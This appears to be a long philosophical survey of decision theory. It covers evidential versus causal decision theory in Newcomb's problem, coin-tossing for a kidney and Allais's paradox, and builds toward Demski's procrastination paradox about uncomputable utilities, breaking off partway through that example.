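EDT and CDT use the same column of utilities but different columns of credences. This is what Joyce means when he denies that they are competing theories of value. They disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should assess her actions.

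The claim holds only if the outcomes are detailed enough. "She takes both boxes" also has a value, 101,000, but this is an average weighted by conditional credences. A causal decision theorist can accept it as a measure of how good the news would be and deny that it is a reason to take only one box. The claim would also have to be stated more carefully if the agent's choice were evidence about what is good as well as about what is in the box.

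MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the same contrast using a causal graph. The agent's disposition influences both her decision and the prediction, which together determine her payoff. An evidential decision theorist conditions on the decision, which is evidence about her disposition and so about the prediction. A causal decision theorist treats the decision as if someone had set it from outside. This cuts the arrow from disposition to decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction, though the payoffs stay the same.

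An observer who only sees someone leave $1,000 on the table therefore cannot tell whether that person has unusual values or uses conditional probabilities.

### Knowing one's own motives

Some defenders of EDT do not want to one-box, and hope to show that their theory doesn't require it. *Egan and Agents* discusses an everyday case by the philosopher Huw Price that makes their idea easier to see. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors discover that a bodily state that precedes a migraine also makes people eat chocolate, and that the chocolate itself does not cause migraines. Eating chocolate is therefore evidence that a migraine is coming, and EDT seems to tell Coco to abstain, although abstaining would not prevent the migraine.

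Now suppose the state works by producing a craving, which Coco can feel, and that 80% of people with the craving get a migraine whether or not they eat chocolate. Once she notices the craving, her credence in a migraine is 0.8 whether she eats or abstains. Eating gives her no further evidence of a migraine, so under EDT she should eat the chocolate.

Ellery Eells applied this reasoning to Newcomb's problem. He argued that whatever the predictor detected must influence a rational agent's choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows those beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the million, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Jeffrey argued similarly that an agent acts on the credences and desirabilities she has at the end of deliberation, when she already knows nearly everything she could learn from her act.

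Lewis granted that the argument works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise people who cannot quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices are also influenced by other things. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that CDT is also demanding, because an agent must weigh every relevant causal relationship. On this view, a comparison of the two theories should use their best versions.

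Brian Skyrms had raised a different difficulty by modeling deliberation as a gradual process. The agent keeps raising her credence in whichever choice currently has the higher evidential value. As she becomes surer of what she will do, the correlation between her choice and the million fades. If she starts out undecided, the correlation is strong and she leans further and further toward one box, until her credence in the million given one-boxing exceeds her credence given two-boxing by only 0.001. The two choices then have equal evidential value. If she leaned any further, two-boxing would have the higher value and she would lean back. So she stays almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who is nearly certain of two-boxing from the start ends up certain of it.

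Huttegger asks why she would stop thinking at that point, since she still regards her choice as evidence and could learn more about her own motives. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional credences continue to converge as she reflects, however close she is to a decision. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing is better, and she starts moving toward it instead, until she is certain she will take both boxes. The credences do not have to become equal for this to happen.

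The reconciliation fails if she believes the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she cannot find out by reflection. Huttegger describes such an agent as not expecting to act with integrity, because something other than her credences, utilities and decision rule influences her choice. This exception covers the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent still treats her choice as strong evidence when she makes it, so for her the two theories disagree as much as before.

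### Ratifiability

Jeffrey made another attempt in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable act, roughly one that still looks best on the supposition that she has chosen it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Suppose that she has decided on an act, and update her credences about the boxes accordingly. The act is ratifiable if its causal value, calculated with the new credences, is at least as high as that of every alternative. In Newcomb's problem the values are:

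| She has decided on | Credence in the million | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

If she decides on one box, she will wish to switch. If she decides on both, she won't. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice.

Causal decision theorists can accept the answer but doubt that EDT produced it. Skyrms points out that applying the test requires the agent to identify states outside her influence, which takes causal judgment. The test also leaves some disagreements between EDT and causal decision theory. In one of Skyrms's cases, a nice demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform. She gets 1 if she performs the first as predicted, 2 if she performs the second as predicted, and nothing if the prediction was wrong. She is certain that the demon was right, and her credence that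 she will perform the first act is 0.9. Both acts are ratifiable, so the test rules out neither. The evidential values are 1 and 2, which favors the second act, but the causal values are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which favors the first.

A mean demon poses a worse problem for the test. The agent loses 50 if she performs the first act as predicted, 100 if she performs the second as predicted, and nothing if the demon predicts wrongly. Whichever act she settles on, she expects that she would lose nothing by performing the other, so neither is ratifiable and the test gives no advice.

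### Why one-boxers are richer

Other evidentialists accept one-boxing and point to its results. In Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Eva one-boxes every month and usually makes $1,000,000, while Casey two-boxes every month and usually makes $1,000. These evidentialists ask why Casey isn't rich if Casey is the rational one.

Lewis answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". When the two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. Yet Lewis thought that the argument ends in a standoff. If a predictor promised to reward whatever is irrational by EDT's standard, then once agents believed the promise, the act that earned the reward would have the higher evidential value and would be rational by that standard. An evidentialist can therefore never expect the irrational choice to earn more, and she can consistently treat the one-boxers' wealth as a sign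 that they chose well. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument does not settle the dispute.

Wells thinks causal decision theorists can do better than a standoff. Suppose an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box, one-boxers will be richer on average, but only because they had better opportunities. Wells takes the same view of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor might, for example, fill the box for people with a brain feature that one-boxers tend to have.

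To compare the theories fairly, Wells devises a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A reliable predictor has forecast which she will do and set a light:

- If the box contains the check and the forecast was "free", the light is on.
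- If the box contains the bill and the forecast was "pay", the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tossed a coin to set the light.

She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Assume the predictor is perfect. If an evidentialist sees that the light is on, she can be certain that the box contains the check if she pays for it, so she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill, and she gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, she loses about $3,667 on average by paying, but is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free. So she will pay $3,000 whatever she sees. Before looking, she knows that this policy loses $2,000 on average. She prefers to pay $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for free, which loses $1,000 on average in total. A causal decision theorist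 looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The evidentialist could do equally well if she could bind herself in advance to taking the box for free, so her loss comes from how she expects to react to the light.

Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a case that favors evidentialists. Suzie must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins her $10 if P is true and loses her $1 if it is false. The second wins her $1 if P is true and loses her $10 if it is false. CDT recommends the first bet because it is better by $9 whether or not P is true, and she cannot affect the past. But if she takes the first bet, P is false and she is certain to lose $1, and if she takes the second, P is true and she is certain to win $1.

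### Ten doses of a cure

Newcomb's problem requires only that a choice be correlated with something it doesn't affect, so it could occur even if predictors like Newcomb's never exist. Spencer, in *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, suggests that realistic examples might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. In many such cases the agent's choice is correlated with the choices of similar people, and the number of those people matters a great deal if the agent is an altruist.

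In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues replace the money with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A contains one dose. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, and is otherwise empty.

| | Ten doses in B | B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both | 11 lives | 1 life |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only B has an evidential value of 9.9 lives and taking both has an evidential value of 1.1, a difference of 8.8. The causal value of taking both is exactly 1 life higher than that of taking only B.

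MacAskill and colleagues then consider an altruist who is unsure which theory is correct. They argue that she should hedge, weighing both her confidence in each theory and how much is at stake under it. Suppose box B might contain a million doses and box A contains a stick of gum. Even someone who leans toward CDT may feel that she should leave box A, since she would lose only the gum if CDT is right. If box A instead contained a million doses, and a full box B added only the gum, taking both would seem wiser. In a study by some of them, people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

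If the altruist has only 1% credence in EDT, hedging doesn't favor one-boxing in the case with ten doses. The weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives for taking only B and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for taking both. They would be equal if EDT's stakes were 99 lives instead of 8.8. But other agents, perhaps far away or in the distant future, may face similar boxes and reason as she does. If her one-boxing is evidence that raises the probability of another agent one-boxing by one percentage point, it adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to EDT's stakes. With 1,025 such agents, EDT's stakes reach 99 lives. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. CDT's stakes remain at one life, because her choice has no effect on what the others do.

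The argument depends on several assumptions about her utility function. She must use the same one for both theories, or the 99 lives and the one life would not be on a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues rely on Joyce's account of value to justify this. Her outcomes must also include what happens to people she will never meet, so the four entries in the table are no longer enough. And she must add distant lives to nearby ones. If she gave a distant life a thousandth of the weight of a nearby one, she would need 1,025,000 correlated agents instead of 1,025. If she cared only about the patients in front of her, no number would be enough, and the same might be true if each further life counted for less as the total rose.

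A shared utility function can favor CDT in the comparison, even though it may seem to favor EDT. MacAskill and colleagues give a case in which box A holds $10,000 for a charity and box B may hold $20,000. The agent has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, faces sums half as large, and gives the money to a cause that cancels out her donations. The stakes are $4,800 for EDT and $10,000 for CDT. They consider such cases rare once the number of correlated agents is large.

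Some agents might tend to choose the opposite of what she does. If they outnumbered those who tend to choose as she does, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think this is unlikely unless she has a reason to regard herself as unusual. In an infinite universe, the total number of lives saved may be infinite whichever choice she makes, so adding up the lives saved cannot rank her options. Comparing ever larger regions around her can rank them, but this conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off.

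An agent who is unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT should presumably also be unsure how to hedge between them, and then how to handle that uncertainty too. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this regress is a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

### What a morally perfect agent knows

In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* (2018), Schwarz argues that morality favors two-boxing. Objective consequentialism is the view that an agent ought to do whatever would lead to the best outcome given all the facts, including those she doesn't know. Schwarz imagines a Newcomb problem in which the payoffs are amounts of moral value, and an agent whose utilities match them exactly. Taking both boxes would lead to the better outcome whether the opaque box is full or empty. So she knows that she morally ought to take both, even though she doesn't know what is in the opaque box.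 According to EDT, doing so would be irrational.

Schwarz concedes that this is not a contradiction, but finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for doing what she knows she ought to do. The argument applies to any theory that recommends one-boxing. Schwarz also extends it beyond consequentialism, because almost any sensible moral theory can be restated as a ranking of outcomes.

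An evidentialist might try to define the moral "ought" in terms of what will happen if the agent performs an act, rather than what would happen if she did. Schwarz doubts that this makes sense once all the facts are given, because they include which act she performs. Given that she takes both boxes, there is no good answer to the question of what will happen if she takes one.

A defender of EDT could instead give up objective values. Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that the conflict between EDT and objective value is general. If options have objective values, it should always be rational to choose the one that is certain to have the highest, and EDT sometimes forbids this. The two disagree about what to conclude, and one is inclined to deny that options have such values. This saves EDT, but it is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that an act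 can turn out to have been the wrong one in light of facts that nobody knew.

Another reply gives up less. It holds that what an agent objectively ought to do need not settle what it is rational for her to do. In a well-known example, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would kill all ten, and blocking neither would save nine. She should block neither, although she knows that this is not the objectively best act. But Schwarz's agent, unlike the rescuer, knows which act is objectively best. Muñoz and Spencer (2020) argue in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that objective "oughts" are not an authoritative guide even when we know what we objectively ought to do. If they are right, Schwarz's agent can know that she objectively ought to take both boxes without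 that knowledge settling her choice.

A reader of Schwarz's post suggested that a morally perfect agent might one-box after all, depending on the probabilistic structure she believes she is facing. This would help if she thought the predictor could somehow respond to her actual choice, but in the problem as stated, the boxes are packed before she chooses.

The same objection applies to the altruist with the doses. She knows that taking both boxes would save exactly one more person than taking only box B, however many distant agents choose as she does. MacAskill and colleagues would have her leave the extra dose behind even if she is 99% confident in CDT.

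## One kidney and two patients: what an outcome must include

The altruist choosing between boxes of a cure counted only the lives saved. Sometimes people also care about how lives are saved. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Whoever doesn't receive it will die. A doctor can give it to one of them outright or toss a fair coin. Many people think she should toss the coin, although exactly one patient survives either way.

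The economist Peter Diamond identified the underlying problem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's argument for adding up individual utilities. The version with Ann and Bob comes from *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015), which works it out in Jeffrey's theory.

### What the toss is worth

If outcomes specify only who lives, the toss cannot be the best option, because its value is the average of the two outcomes' values, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two. If "Ann lives" and "Bob lives" are each worth 10, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as giving the kidney to either patient outright. If Ann's survival is worth 12 and Bob's 10, the toss is worth 11, but giving the kidney to Ann is worth 12.

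The result changes if outcomes also include how the doctor chose the recipient. Suppose giving the kidney outright is worth 10 and giving it after a fair coin toss is worth 11, whoever receives it. Suppose also that the doctor's credence that she will toss is 0.6.

| | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Ann receives it outright | 0.2 | 10 |
| Bob receives it outright | 0.2 | 10 |
| Ann receives it after a toss | 0.3 | 11 |
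| Bob receives it after a toss | 0.3 | 11 |

Tossing is now worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 11 = 11, and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 10, so she should toss.

Valuing the toss at 11 is consistent with averaging, Bolker's condition that "A or B" must lie between A and B in value. "Ann receives the kidney" is worth (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 11) / 0.5 = 10.6, and so is "Bob receives the kidney". "Ann or Bob receives the kidney" covers all four rows of the table and is also worth 10.6, as averaging requires. Tossing is a different proposition, which covers only the last two rows, worth 11 each. The calculation that made the toss worth 10 used the value of "Ann receives it" where Jeffrey's equation uses the value of "Ann receives it after a toss". As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, the theory does not require these values to be equal.

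The extra unit for fairness affects how much risk the doctor should accept in order to hold the toss. Suppose that the kidney may spoil while the doctor arranges the toss, and that losing both patients is worth 0. If the chance of spoiling is p, tossing is worth 11 × (1 − p), which is more than 10 as long as p is below 1/11, or about 9%. A doctor who would abandon the toss to avoid a 1% risk must value the fair outcome at no more than about 10.1.

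The fuller description also explains why one toss is enough. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favor, giving her the kidney is worth 11, and tossing again is worth no more. Giving it to Bob at that point would ignore the toss, so "after a fair toss" must mean "as the toss determined".

### What might have happened

Once Bob has lost the coin toss, having had a chance of a kidney makes no medical difference to him. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1952 that since a coin cannot land both heads and tails, what would have happened on tails should not "contaminate" the evaluation of what happens on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson call the underlying assumption, that only what actually happens matters, ethical actualism.

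They distinguish it from separability, which requires comparing two options only in the states where they differ. Suppose Ann gets the kidney on heads and Bob gets it on tails. The toss differs from giving the kidney to Ann only on tails, so if the toss is better, separability implies that it is better for Bob to receive the kidney than for Ann to. The toss differs from giving it to Bob only on heads, so if the toss is better than that too, it is better for Ann to receive it than for Bob to. These two conclusions cannot both be true if the way the coin lands doesn't matter in itself.

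Bradley and Stefánsson think that rationality requires neither assumption. They add counterfactuals to Jeffrey's propositions rather than just labelling an outcome "fair", because the label does not explain what makes the outcome fair. The doctor who values fairness prefers "the coin lands heads and Ann receives the kidney, but Bob would have received it on tails" to "the coin lands heads and Ann receives the kidney, and she would also have received it on tails". Bradley and Stefánsson show that preferences of this kind can satisfy all of Bolker's conditions. They acknowledge that their explanation is only partial, since it leaves open why an unrealized chance should have moral value.

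### Allais and the regret of losing a sure gain

Allais's puzzle has a similar structure. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of 100 tickets at random, and four lotteries pay as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

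Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Suppose that each $100 is worth one unit of utility. L1 is then worth 24.09 and L2 24, while L3 is worth 8.25 and L4 8.16. The difference is 0.09 in both pairs, because the lotteries in each pair pay the same on tickets 35–100. The two differences would be equal whatever utilities we assigned to amounts of money, so utilities that depend only on money cannot explain these preferences.

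Now suppose that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 has a utility of −10 instead of 0. The expected utility of L1 falls by 0.1 to 23.99, so L2 is now better than L1, while L3 is still better than L4. To make L2 better, the regret has to be equivalent to losing more than $900, because it has only a 1% chance of occurring.

For regret to support the common pattern, losing a sure gain must also be worse than losing a possible one, or the chooser must not find out what she missed. Ticket 1 pays nothing in L3 but $2,400 in L4, so someone who chose L3 and drew ticket 1 would have done better with L4. If she would mind this as much as losing a sure gain, L3 also falls by 0.1, to 8.15, and she should choose L4. But if she wins nothing with L3 and never sees her ticket, there is only a 1 in 67 chance that she missed $2,400.

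The certainty matters less if each lottery has its own draw. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an experiment in which most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. They use a formula in which regret grows steeply with the amount missed. Someone who takes the certain $3,000 can miss at most $1,000. Someone who takes the 25% chance of $3,000 has a 15% chance of both winning nothing and missing $4,000 that the other lottery would have paid. With strong enough regret, the formula reproduces both majority choices.

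Averaging does not by itself rule out Allais's pattern. "She takes L1" and "she takes L3" are different propositions with no worlds in common. Averaging requires the value of each to lie between the values of its own best and worst parts, and the value of "she takes L1 or L3" to lie between the values of the two. It does not connect the value of winning nothing in L1 with the value of winning nothing in L3. Allais's pattern conflicts with averaging only if we also assume that outcomes with the same money are equally good. Jeffrey could have rejected that assumption to allow the pattern, but like Savage, he thought the pattern revealed an error of judgment.

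Other theories leave the outcomes as sums of money and change the formula. The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a function for the agent's attitude to risk, which accommodates Allais's pattern. But Bradley and Stefánsson note that her formula never ranks a lottery above its best prize, so it cannot rank tossing a coin for the kidney above giving it to either patient outright unless the outcomes are described in more detail.

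### What else an outcome may have to register

Schwarz's textbook chapter *Utility* provides a test for when a description is detailed enough. Schwarz calls a proposition a concern if the agent is indifferent between all the ways it could be true. "Exactly one patient lives" is a concern for a doctor who cares only about the number of survivors, but not for one who values a fair toss. To reach that level of detail, a doctor with ordinary moral views may have to include several features:

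- Side effects: a transplant may save Ann but leave a living donor in poor health.
- Distribution: two treatments may each add ten years of life, one by giving all ten to Ann and the other by giving Ann and Bob five each. Someone who cares about equality would not be indifferent.
- Timing: a kidney this week spares Ann a year of dialysis that she would need if it came next year.
- How a result came about: Ann may receive the kidney because of a toss or because of a bribe.
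- Who did it: a doctor may think she has a special duty not to lie herself, not just a reason to reduce the number of lies that people tell.
- Promises and rights: if Ann's sister donated the kidney for Ann, or if the doctor had promised it to her, tossing a coin would wrong Ann.

This much detail would add many nonsensical acts to Savage's theory, but Jeffrey's does not need them.

Another feature is whether the agent caused a harm or failed to prevent it. A physician who can prescribe an experimental drug may think it worse to cause a death with the drug than to allow one by withholding it. Her utility then depends on what happens to the patient and on what would have happened otherwise. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object that such utilities can lead to absurd choices. In their example, someone playing Russian roulette chooses between a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death.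 Surviving the first gamble when the second would have been fatal has utility 1, surviving the second when the first would have been fatal has utility 0.5, and everything else has utility 0. If the two results are independent, the first gamble has expected utility 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second has 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so maximizing expected utility means choosing the more dangerous gamble.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial or require cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of people would avoid a new arrest if released, and 6/7 would if required to post bail. Again assuming independence, bail prevents a new arrest for 1/7 of people and causes one for 5/42. A judge who gives harms the state causes twice the weight of harms it prevents would choose release. Koch and colleagues prove that such utilities satisfy von Neumann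 and Morgenstern's axioms when outcomes include what would have happened under each option. The same preferences can violate the axioms when outcomes include only what actually happens. But the fuller outcomes are harder to learn about, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

### Writing a duty into utility

Many moral theories include duties that do not seem to depend on good results. Some philosophers try to fit these theories into the formula by counting whether a person keeps or breaks a duty as part of the outcome, which is called consequentializing.

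Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for their organs. If each life is worth 1, killing is better by 4. If an outcome in which she kills someone has an additional value of −10, killing is worse by 6. The penalty has to apply only to killings by her. If killings by others carried the same penalty, she would have to kill one person to prevent two of them. It also has to apply only to the killing she is now considering, or she would have to kill one person today to stop herself from killing two tomorrow. Under EDT, a penalty for past wrongs would also give her a reason to avoid any act that was merely a sign that she had committed one.

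A penalty of 10 does not make the prohibition absolute, since killing one person to save 12 would still be better. A larger penalty only raises the number of people she would have to save. For an absolute prohibition, every outcome in which she kills an innocent person must be worse than every outcome in which she does not, whatever else happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this ranking gives implausible results under risk, because almost every act has some chance of killing someone. A surgeon who followed it could not drive to an urgent operation if walking were even slightly less likely to kill a pedestrian. The ranking also violates continuity.

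Acts that are admirable but optional raise another problem. Giving a kidney to a stranger may be the best thing someone can do, but few people think it is a duty. If the right act is the one with the highest moral utility, donating becomes a duty. The philosophers Douglas Portmore and Seth Lazar respond by separating the moral ranking of outcomes from how much the agent must sacrifice.

Even a ranking that matches the original theory's verdicts may not preserve its explanations. Someone might believe that killing the healthy person is wrong because it violates that person's rights, and that the outcome is bad because the act is wrong. The number −10 can represent how strongly this counts, but not why. Putting different moral theories into the same form can still make their differences clearer, because it shows which features of an act distinguish outcomes in each theory.

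### When two outcomes should count as different

Critics object that a decision theorist with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes can make any choices consistent. In *Utility*, Schwarz accepts that no pattern of behavior violates the theory by itself, since the agent might want to behave that way.

Some redescriptions are natural. Schwarz's example is Emily, who won't pay £70 for a concert ticket but buys one from a neighbor for £50. The day before the concert, she turns down an offer of £70 for it. By then she has made plans and is looking forward to the evening, so giving up the ticket is worse for her than never having had it. Economists have seen such behavior as a violation of expected utility theory, but it is consistent with the theory if the outcomes include this difference.

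Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) includes a harder case. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. The cycle disappears if "staying home when he could have gone to Rome" and "staying home when he could have gone mountaineering" count as different outcomes. He can then rank the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second. But if such distinctions are always available, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

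Broome answers that outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. If avoiding a frightening trip really is cowardly, and this is a reason to mind staying at home, then Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. Otherwise they are the same and his preferences are irrational. Similarly, a doctor can distinguish a kidney given after a fair toss from one given outright, because giving each patient a chance is a plausible reason to prefer the toss. She could not distinguish outcomes by the date on the coin, because the date is no reason to prefer one to another.

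This answer requires a judgment about which preferences are justified, and the formula does not supply one. That is a problem for moderate Humeans, who hold that reason requires preferences to be consistent but never rules out a particular preference. Broome argues that consistency has no content unless reason also requires indifference between some outcomes. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that this does not undermine moderate Humeanism. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it does not address whether that description is legitimate. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticizes saving the axioms by redescription, because this could make them vacuous. Others accept that the theory rules out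 no choices and use it to organize an account of what an agent believes and wants.

A redescription can still be tested against the agent's other choices. If regret explains someone's choice of L2, then in other situations too, losing a sure gain should matter to her about as much as losing $900. If fairness is worth one unit to the doctor, she should accept up to a 9% risk of spoiling the kidney. Such tests can show whether an agent cares about a difference, but not whether she should. They also require someone to have recorded the difference, which matters for models fitted to people's choices about who should get a kidney.

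### From individual utilities to a social one

The doctor's utilities are supposed to reflect what is good for Ann and Bob. Harsanyi's theorem gives one account of how such a social utility function relates to individual ones. In Broome's version, each person's preferences and the social preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms. The social preferences also satisfy a Pareto condition: society is indifferent between two prospects if everyone is, and it prefers one to the other if someone does and nobody has the opposite preference.

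Broome sets each utility scale so that the proposition true in every world has a value of 0. He also assumes that for each person, there is some proposition that matters to that person but is neutral for everyone else. It follows that for every proposition A,

P(A) × V(A) = Σ eᵢ × Pᵢ(A) × Vᵢ(A)

Here P and V are society's credence and desirability, Pᵢ and Vᵢ are those of person i, and each weight eᵢ is positive. If everyone has the same credences as society, the credences cancel out and V(A) is a weighted sum of the individual desirabilities. Choosing a suitable unit for each person's scale turns it into an unweighted sum.

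A bet shows why the credences have to agree. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. If it rains, Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 1. If it doesn't, Ann loses 1 and Bob gains 1. Each of them expects to gain 0.8, so the Pareto condition favors the bet. But the gain and loss cancel out in every world, so a society that values each world at the sum of their utilities has no reason to prefer the bet.

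One response is to apply the Pareto condition only to final outcomes, since Ann and Bob agree about the bet only because they disagree about the weather. But this requires outcomes whose value does not depend on anyone's beliefs, and Bolker's axioms rule these out, because every proposition divides into further possibilities. Broome therefore makes the credences agree by assuming that people's preferences are unbounded and largely independent. A nuclear war is near the bottom of most people's rankings, so independence would require, for each person, something just as bad for that person but neutral for everyone else. Broome finds this implausible. He has more confidence in a version of the theorem in which each person's utility measures what is good for that person rather than what the person prefers. That version uses the same probabilities for everyone, so it does not need the strong assumptions.

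Broome also thinks Jeffrey's theory suits this purpose well, even though, as a theory of choice, it seems to him to give the wrong advice in cases like Newcomb's problem. The theorem is about which prospects are better, and news value can measure this even if it is a poor guide to action.

The kidney case challenges even this version of the theorem. Let survival be worth 10 to each patient and death 0:

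| | Value for Ann | Value for Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Give it to Bob | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If social utility is the sum of these numbers, the toss is no better than giving the kidney outright. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, someone who prefers the toss could reject independence as a requirement on social preferences. Jeffrey's theory has no independence axiom and already allows a fair outcome to be worth 11. In his theory, preferring the toss conflicts with the Pareto condition instead. If Ann is equally well off whether she receives the kidney outright or after a toss, and Bob dies in both cases, neither outcome is better for anyone. The Pareto condition then requires society to be indifferent between them, but the doctor values the first at 10 and the second at 11.

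A defender of the theorem can reply that unfairness is bad for the person who suffers it. If dying after losing a fair toss is worth 1 to Bob and dying without having had a chance is worth 0, the values for Ann and Bob add up to 11 in the fair outcome and 10 in the unfair one, so the theorem is consistent with the doctor's view. But suppose Bob dies without learning how the doctor chose. It is not obvious that having had a chance in a coin toss made his life go any better. Anyone who thinks it didn't, but still thinks the doctor should toss the coin, has to accept that one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone.

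## The button that can always wait: utility over endless futures

The doctor's outcomes had to include how she chose and what might have happened, but all of those facts were settled on the day of the transplant. Other preferences depend on the whole future. Abram Demski gives a simple example in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020).

An agent has a button she can press on any day, and the days never run out. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. She loses nothing by waiting one more day, because she can press tomorrow for the same 10. But if she reasons this way every day, she never presses the button and ends up with −10. Demski calls this the procrastination paradox.

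### Why no program can compute this utility

We can write each possible history of the button as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each idle day and a 1 for each day she presses it. Suppose a program reads the digits in order and has to output the history's utility. If it reaches a 1, it can stop and output 10. If the string contains only zeros, it should output −10, but no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. A program that stops after a million zeros will also output −10 for the history in which she first presses on day 1,000,001, which is worth 10. A program that keeps reading until it finds a 1 will never output anything for the all-zeros string.

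Allowing approximate answers does not help. On the usual definition, a utility function is computable if some program, given any history and any margin of error ε, outputs a number within ε of the history's utility in finite time. The program reads only finitely many digits of the history before it stops, so it outputs the same number for every history that begins with those digits. The utilities of all these histories are within ε of that number, and therefore within 2ε of each other. So for any history and any margin, there is a day after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. Mathematicians call this property continuity.

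If never pressing is worth −10, continuity requires the value of pressing on day n to approach −10 as n grows. One such function is −10 + 20 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which gives 10 on day 1, about 0 on day 70 and about −9.9 on day 500. A program can compute this function, but it describes an agent for whom pressing on day 500 is hardly better than never pressing, whereas Demski's agent does not care on which day it presses the button.

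Continuity also rules out the doubling prizes of the St. Petersburg game, which ends when a coin lands heads. Whatever utility an agent gives to an endless run of tails, some histories that begin with a long run of tails have far larger prizes. Someone who wants utility to be computable may welcome this, since continuity removes two paradoxes.

One might try to make the button's utility computable by adding a digit to the front of each history's description that is 1 if the agent ever presses. A program would then need to read only that digit. Demski objects that the new code includes strings that describe no possible history, such as a 1 followed by endless zeros, which would mean that she presses the button but not on any day. The agent also cannot observe the extra digit, because she sees only one day at a time.

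People often know which of two options is better without calculating the value of either. Someone who finds a $100 bill can see that picking it up is better than leaving it, without working out what the money will buy. This counts against the main argument for requiring computability, which is that an agent cannot use a utility function she cannot calculate.

### Valuing the event instead

Demski proposes that the agent value propositions directly, as in Jeffrey's theory. She can value the proposition "She never presses the button" at −10 without inspecting an endless string. She also needs a credence in it, which she can update as the days pass.

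Suppose she starts with a credence of 1/4 that she will never press, and a credence of 3/4 × 2⁻ⁿ that she will press on day n. That is 3/8 for day 1, 3/16 for day 2 and so on, adding up to 3/4. Her prospects are worth 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × (−10) = 5.

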